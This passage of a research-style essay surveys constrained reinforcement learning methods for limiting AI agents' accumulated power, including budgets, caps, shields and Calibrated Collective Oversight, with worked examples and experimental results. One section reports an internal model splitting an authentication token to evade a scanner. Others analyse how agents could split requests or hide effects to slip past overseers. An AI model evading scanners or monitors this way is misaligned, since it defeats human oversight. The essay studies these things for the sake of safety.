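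Suppose the baseline policy would take 30 steps and hit 2 obstacles on average. That leaves 3 units of the budget unused, or 0.1 per step. One version of the method sets L to the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.1 for each expected remaining step, so L starts at 2 + 3 = 5. Later, the robot reaches a clear square from which the baseline would hit 1 more obstacle in 20 more steps, so L is 1 + 2 = 3. The robot may take a shortcut over an obstacle if the expected remaining cost, including that obstacle, is 1.6 with 12 steps left, because L would then be 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8. It may not take one with an expected cost of 2.5 and 10 steps left, because L would rise to 3.5.

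When the robot finds a better policy within these limits, that policy becomes the new baseline and the designers recalculate L. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence stays within the budget and performs at least as well as the one before. However, the limits may exclude the best policy unless the baseline is already close to it.

The experiments varied obstacle coverage between 0 and 50% of the grid and averaged results over 20 trials. Planners with the equal-share rule stayed within the budget but hardly improved on the cautious policy they started from. Both Lyapunov planners also stayed within the budget. The one based on policy iteration, which follows the procedure above, performed well throughout, but the one based on value iteration performed worse as obstacles became denser. The Lagrangian planner was close to the best in most settings but began to exceed the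 budget as density grew.

In a further test, neural networks were trained on the task without a model of the grid. Once a Lyapunov agent had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe, whereas Lagrangian agents often earned less and were more likely to exceed the budget during training. The proofs assume exact calculations, so the evidence that the method works for learning agents comes from these experiments. A follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), extended the method from a small set of discrete moves to continuous actions.

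### Putting the remaining budget into the state

A Lyapunov function still bounds only the expected total. To limit every run, the agent has to know how much it has actually used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d₀, and after a step with cost l it becomes:

z′ = (z − l) / γ

Dividing by the cost's discount factor γ keeps the units consistent over time. The experiments used γ = 1, so the rule was plain subtraction. When z falls below 0, a large fixed penalty replaces the agent's usual score. Costs can't be negative, so an agent that exceeds the budget can never get back within it, and checking z at every step is equivalent to checking the total at the end.

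Since z is now part of the state, a designer can use any ordinary learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1, provided that some policy can. A finite penalty only approximates this.

Sootla and colleagues tested simulated pendulums, a robot arm and wheeled robots, usually with 100 runs for each of five random seeds. On a double pendulum, the methods that constrain the average behaved much like the weighted coin, meeting the budget on average by spending heavily from some starting positions and little from others. On the single pendulum, every run of the Sauté agents stayed within the budget, while in the harder robot tasks a few runs exceeded it. When they removed z from the double-pendulum agent's state but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and did its task worse. The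 method doesn't prevent agents from exceeding the budget during training.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies this kind of safety state to language models during text generation. Other successors deal with randomness, which makes plain subtraction unreliable when the aim is to limit the expected total. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) allow an action only if the lowest expected cost from then on fits the remaining budget. Suppose 5 units remain, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent must use at least 8 units or to one where it can use none. The lowest expected cost is 4, so the action is allowed. If the agent reaches the first state, it still has 5 units but needs 8, so no action is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use plain subtraction only in deterministic environments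 and track a different quantity in random ones.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Each state carries a "safety level", the highest probability still allowed, and the agent divides this allowance among the possible outcomes of its action. With a level of 5% before a coin toss, it could assign 8% to one outcome and 2% to the other, because the average is still 5%. They prove that the agent stays within the limit during training and use, as long as the designers know the dynamics that affect safety. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of those dynamics instead, so its guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy, and its theory focuses mainly on deterministic environments.

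A rule without memory can't properly enforce a limit on a running total. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies *shields*, which are filters that replace an agent's unsafe actions. A common type of shield blocks any action that raises the probability of disaster by more than a set factor. Two actions can each pass this test but together exceed the limit, so whether the second is acceptable depends on whether the agent took the first.

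They also prove that no shield can always enforce such a limit without ever interfering with a safe agent. In their example, the agent enters one of two rooms at random, each with one safe and one fatal action, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit. But the shield has information only about the room the agent is in, so it can't distinguish this agent from one that would choose the fatal action in both.

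### A power budget of five units

Suppose the cost of each step is the rise in the agent's attainable utility for one auxiliary goal compared with doing nothing, on a scale where the prize is worth 100, and the budget is 5. An agent that gains 0.05 per step has to stop after 100 steps, and one that gains 0.005 per step has to stop after 1,000. Splitting a gain into smaller steps doesn't help, because the cost is the absolute rise and every rise is added to the running total. In the ten-step walk, the first five steps use 4.7 units and the sixth would bring the total to 5.6. An agent that has to stay within the budget in every run, and whose task is to reach the prize, therefore has no reason to start the walk.

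The designers can also control how quickly the agent uses the budget. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, recalculates the limit at every step:

limit for this step = remaining budget / remaining steps

With a budget of 5 units over 200 steps, the limit starts at 0.025. If the agent gains nothing for 100 steps, the limit rises to 0.05, and if it gains nothing until the last step, it can take all 5 units at once. Tomashevskiy's theorem assumes that the limits add up to no more than the budget, which isn't true for an agent that saves its allowance. The agent's total gain still stays within the budget, since no step can use more than what remains. The rule needs a permitted fallback action at every step.

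In four simulated driving tasks, where the cost was driving too close to other vehicles, Tomashevskiy's filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline was the same agent without a filter, so the result doesn't show how much the running total contributed.

Delayed gains remain a problem, because without a rollout the running total includes only the small rise at signing and misses most of each gain. The fifty-step contract adds 0.61 to the total, so an agent with a budget of 5 could sign eight of them, each for a different auxiliary goal. If the designers add up these amounts across goals, the eight contracts use 4.8 units of the budget and raise attainable utility by 321.

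The designers could instead count every rise, whatever caused it. The five-step contract would then cost 5.85 in total, but a simple counter would exceed 5 only on the last step, when it may be too late to act. Brahmanage and Kumar's check looks ahead, so it would block the signing if the agent couldn't cancel the contract later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for filters that look only one or a few steps ahead. It trains a model to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, and reports considerably safer training in simulated navigation.

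Counting every rise has the same flaw as the starting state baseline: growth that the agent didn't cause would use up its budget and give it a reason to interfere. An inaction rollout avoids this, but the running total is then only as accurate as the rollout. With a five-step rollout, a budget of 5 would rule out the five-step contract but still allow a fifty-step one.

A budget that never resets will eventually stop a useful agent from making further gains. Resetting the budget allows gains to add up again, as they did between epochs in the 2018 proposal. For agents that run indefinitely, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adapts the approach to tasks judged by their long-run average. But for power, a limit on the average cost per step would be as weak as a cap on each step.

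### A cap on the level of power

Designers could also limit how much power the agent has at any moment, instead of how much it gains. Safe reinforcement learning has a standard form for such limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, requires h(x) ≤ 0 at every step, where h is a function of the state. For power:

h(x) = attainable utility in state x − cap

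An agent can't get around the cap by taking many small steps, because the cap is a fixed limit on its current power, however it gained that power. The cap also lets the agent borrow power and return it as often as it likes. A total budget doesn't, because penalties can't be negative, so returning power restores none of the budget. The table compares three limits, with the cap set 5 units above the agent's starting power. The first two limits count only increases in power relative to doing nothing.

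| | Limit of 0.1 per step | Total budget of 5 | Cap on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains 0.1 per step for 200 steps | Permits all 20 units | Stops it after 50 steps | Stops it after 50 steps |
| The agent borrows 1 unit for each job and returns it | Never permits it | Permits five jobs | Permits any number |
| The agent's power rises by 10 while it idles | Has no effect | Has no effect | Requires the agent to shed 5 |

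The last row shows a drawback of the cap. Suppose a manager leaves and the company's software automatically transfers her accounts to the office assistant. The assistant did nothing to get them, but it is now over the cap and has to act. It could pass the accounts to a colleague or delete them, and both options satisfy the cap equally well. Any agent whose surroundings make it more powerful has the same incentive to interfere as under the starting state baseline. A higher cap makes this rarer, but it also lets the agent gain more power on purpose.

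The agent also has to avoid states from which it can't stay under the cap. Brahmanage and Kumar describe this problem for fixed limits in general. With a cap of 98.5, the five-step contract keeps the agent's attainable utility under the cap when the agent signs it, at 95.10, and for the next three steps, but then attainable utility rises to 99.00. The designers therefore have to check the highest attainable utility the agent would reach later if it did its best to stay low, which requires a model or a learned estimate of the future. A learned policy may still exceed the cap occasionally. For example, *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) trains robots under limits of this kind, but its guarantee holds only in expectation.

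### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Developers of language models have no agreed measure of power to add up, but they can monitor a whole sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. When a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, the model split the token into two fragments and reassembled it while its program was running, so the scanner never saw the whole token. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the actions so far and can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more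 of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The post gives no catch rates, and the replays didn't always reproduce the original behavior. The monitor carries information from one step to the next, as a running total does, but it relies on recognizing a suspicious sequence and sets no limit on how much access the model can accumulate.

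## Penalty strength adjusted from observed harm: Calibrated Collective Oversight (2026)

The penalties described so far use a λ that designers choose in advance or find by trial during training. Calibrated Collective Oversight, which Overman and Bayati presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adjusts λ while the agent is operating, raising it after a harmful step and gradually lowering it while no harm occurs.

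As in AUP, the penalty is a sum of absolute differences between acting and taking a default action, but it compares scores from several *overseers* instead of attainable utilities. Overseers are AI models that the designers trust but that may be less capable than the agent. A language model can score an action directly, so the method doesn't require computing optimal values or simulating a stretch of inaction.

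Suppose an office assistant can finish a report with the files it has, which is the default and worth 0.5, or first ask for access to the manager's mailbox, which is worth 0.8. Three overseers rate the acceptability of the default at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and that of the request at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. The differences add up to 0.5, so with penalty strength λ the request is worth 0.8 − 0.5λ. The assistant asks for access if λ is below 0.6 and otherwise uses the files it has. An action that the overseers rate above the default also incurs a penalty, as gains do under AUP.

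### How λ moves

After each step, the designers observe a loss between 0 and 1 that measures the harm done, and they change λ:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the loss rate the designers tolerate, and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005.

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced the update and tested it on a simulated robot crossing a space full of pedestrians. In that test, λ set how strongly the robot avoided people. The robot stayed safe when η was high enough for it to adapt quickly, but it collided with people when η was near zero.

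The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over n steps, λ rises by η for each unit of loss and falls by ηα for each step, so:

total loss = αn + (final λ − starting λ) / η

To limit the total loss, it is therefore enough to limit λ. Write λ̄ for the value at which the penalty outweighs every advantage, so that the agent takes the default in every state. At λ̄ or above, the agent does no harm and λ falls. One step can raise λ by at most η, so λ never exceeds λ̄ + η. With λ₀ for the starting value, this gives Overman and Bayati's theorem, which they state as an average per step:

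total loss ≤ αn + (λ̄ − λ₀) / η + 1

The proof requires that the default action cause no loss in any state and that the overseers give every other action a positive penalty, since otherwise λ̄ might not exist. It also requires a finite number of states and actions, a starting λ no higher than λ̄ + η, and an accurate loss after every step. The bound holds even if an adversary picks which situations come up. Designers can run the method without knowing λ̄, but they can't calculate the bound without it.

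### An allowance that grows with time

Take α = 0.05, λ̄ = 10, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1. The bound is then 5% of the steps plus 101.

| Steps | Total loss allowed | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 106 (no limit at all) | above 100% |
| 1,000 | 151 | 15.1% |
| 10,000 | 601 | 6.0% |
| 100,000 | 5,101 | 5.1% |

Harm can come very close to this bound. Overman and Bayati construct a world with a single state, a harmless default and one harmful action. If the harmful action has an advantage of 10 and a penalty of 1, λ̄ is 10. The agent does harm on each of the first 106 steps while λ climbs past 10. It then takes the default 15 times, and after that does harm on every twentieth step. After 10,000 steps the total loss is 600, one unit below the bound.

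α alone sets the pattern of one harmful step in twenty. After one full loss, 19 clean steps return λ to its earlier value for any η. The update does not depend on whether the damage has been repaired. Under a whole-run budget, an agent that has used up its allowance has to stop, but here the allowance grows by 0.05 units with every step.

If each loss left a lasting gain in power, the total gain would therefore have no limit. Suppose each harmful step in the one-state world consists of accepting an offer that raises the agent's power by 1%, and the designers count each acceptance as a full loss. After about 11,900 steps, the agent would have accepted 695 offers, enough to make it a thousand times as powerful, and its average loss would have stayed within the bound throughout.

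A period with little harm also loosens the constraint. Suppose λ starts at 10 and no tempting harmful action is available for 2,000 steps, so λ falls to 0. If one then becomes available, the agent can take it 106 times in a row before λ rises above 10 again. Its average loss over the whole period is 5.03%, almost exactly on target. Without a floor, λ would keep falling below 0, and the penalty would become a bonus for departing from the default. In their software experiment, Overman and Bayati kept λ from going below 0, which doesn't weaken the bound.

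The method is also a poor fit for rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. The loss at each step is capped at 1, so a catastrophe counts the same as any other full loss, and one catastrophe in 10,000 steps amounts to a loss rate of 0.01%. They see the method as a complement to monitoring individual actions for extreme risks.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object more broadly to methods that control a long-run average, because they "cannot retire an incident that has already occurred". In their example, a hospital's contract lets at most 5% of an AI system's released answers fail an automatic check. Their method withholds answers until it has enough evidence to certify a confidence level for release. With high probability, its bound on the failure rate then holds at every moment, with a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. This fixes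 the bad start, but the total number of failures can still grow, since 5% of 10,000 released answers is 500.

### Steps too small for the overseers

Small steps can also weaken the penalty by making harm harder to detect. Overman and Bayati show that if every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action's value exceeds the default's by more than B, then a λ of B/κ is enough to prevent all harm. With B = 1 and κ = 0.1, this gives the λ̄ of 10 used above.

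Suppose the office assistant splits a request for broad access into ten narrow ones, and the overseers' scores differ by 0.01 for each. If each narrow request is worth as much to the assistant as the broad one was, perhaps because it removes that day's obstacle, the necessary λ rises from 10 to 100, and the allowance for 10,000 steps rises from 601 to 1,501. If the benefit of each request shrinks in proportion to its penalty, the necessary λ stays at 10 and the assistant gains nothing by splitting.

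Errors in the scores can also raise the necessary λ. If the overseers' errors can total as much as 0.04 for any action, the margin κ can shrink by twice that, from 0.1 to 0.02, and the necessary λ rises to 50.

The outcome is much worse if every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the default. The penalty on that action is then zero at any λ, and the theorem no longer applies. Each loss still raises λ, so the agent would end up refusing useful actions that the overseers can distinguish from the default, while continuing to take the harmful one.

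### Losses that arrive late

Harm often becomes visible only some time after the action that caused it. Overman and Bayati cover the case in which each loss arrives at most D steps late and the designers update λ whenever one comes in:

total loss ≤ αn + (λ̄ − λ₀) / η + D + 1

With D = 50, the allowance for 10,000 steps rises from 601 to 651. The extra 50 units are the harm an agent can do while λ is out of date. Suppose signing the fifty-step contract counts as a full loss, but the designers see the loss only when the contract matures. The agent could sign 51 contracts, one per step, before the first loss affected λ. The delay hardly changes the average loss over a long run, but raising λ doesn't cancel the 50 contracts that have yet to mature.

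Unlike an inaction rollout, this method needs no simulation of the future, but someone must keep watching until the effect appears. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) studies the case where an operator can follow only K pending cases at a time, as when a clinic has limited capacity for patient follow-up. Its method controls the error rate of predictions rather than an agent's actions, but the update has the same form.

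When the operator can follow every case, the gap between actual and target loss shrinks in proportion to d/T, where d is the longest delay and T is the number of steps. When the operator has room to follow only K cases, the gap shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), provided the method corrects for the cases nobody followed. For a longest delay of 50 steps and a total of 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, these rates give gaps of 0.005 with full tracking, 0.019 with room for three cases and 0.071 with room for one.

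Errors in the observed losses matter more than delays if the errors are biased in one direction. Suppose each observed loss can be wrong by up to 0.1. Random errors that average zero add about 24 units to the 601, with 95% probability, but understating every loss by 0.1 can add 1,000. An agent that is good at hiding its effects would cause this consistent understatement.

### Experiments with games and code

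Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, scored each available action by its likely benefit in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. Each run started with λ = 0 and η = 0.1. The table gives averages over 10 runs of 100 steps for two games.

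| | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Calibrated Collective Oversight attributes the overshoot at the 5% target to runs too short for the effect of the starting λ to fade. In the first game, oversight at the 15% target did not measurably reduce reward, though the scores varied a lot between runs. In the second, it reduced reward by about a fifth.

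The default action was harmless in this benchmark because the experimenters could count every action's violations before choosing the default. An operator outside a benchmark would have to find a harmless default without those counts.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks, a harmful patch got through in 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0% of tasks when the target was 5%, 10% and 20% respectively, compared with 55.0% without oversight. At the 5% target, the agent solved 14.3% of tasks, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% when it always took the default.

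Hitting the target is weak evidence that the overseers are good, because better overseers mainly allow more useful work at the same loss rate. Summing the updates shows that the average loss depends only on α and on where λ starts and ends. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove a similar result for a method that sets a threshold on a language model's risk scores. Its long-run violation rate approaches the target however the method weights past examples. When Overman and Bayati repeated their software test with other models and a target of 10%, the loss rate was 12.2% with one overseer and 9.7% with ten.

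A further experiment, which does use attainable utilities, compares the method directly with a fixed λ. An agent crosses a 10 × 12 grid where eight species are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and each auxiliary goal is to avoid harming one species. Overman and Bayati matched the two methods at about the same rate of harmful steps, 22.5% for the fixed λ and 22.9% for the adjusted one. The adjusted λ earned a reward of 70 against 62, and its harm rate varied much less between runs. On a shared winter map, it let the agent visit 36 squares, compared with 19 under the fixed λ, but it also led to more harm (55 against 19). The result supports adjusting λ when conditions change, but the losses in these experiments were all ethical violations, faulty patches or harm to animals, not gains in power.

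### Counting power as the loss

If designers used the agent's gain in power over the default as the loss, the default would automatically be harmless, but a limit on the average gain would be as weak as a cap on each step. To hold the total gain to 0.1 over 10,000 steps, with power on a scale from 0 to 1, they would need an α of 0.00001. They would also have to start λ at λ̄ + η to cancel the rest of the bound, which is otherwise at least as large as the whole scale. λ would then take 100,000 steps to fall to λ̄, and the agent would only follow the default until then.

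The loss could instead be 1 on every step when the agent's power is above a cap. This counts power that the agent keeps, but then doing nothing may not be harmless. The office assistant that inherited a departing manager's accounts is over the cap even when it idles, so λ rises on every step while the assistant idles and keeps the accounts.

A default that hands back access would avoid this. Lekeufack and colleagues require only that the cautious choice has a low average loss over some number of steps, though they warn that such a choice doesn't always exist. If the default always brings the agent under the cap within ten steps, its average loss over 200 steps is at most 5%, and their theorem would limit the time above the cap to 800 of the first 10,000 steps. It wouldn't limit how far above the cap the agent goes, since the loss is 1 whenever the agent is above it. The theorem also assumes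 that the system always carries out the action the rule selects, and an agent far enough above the cap might prevent that.
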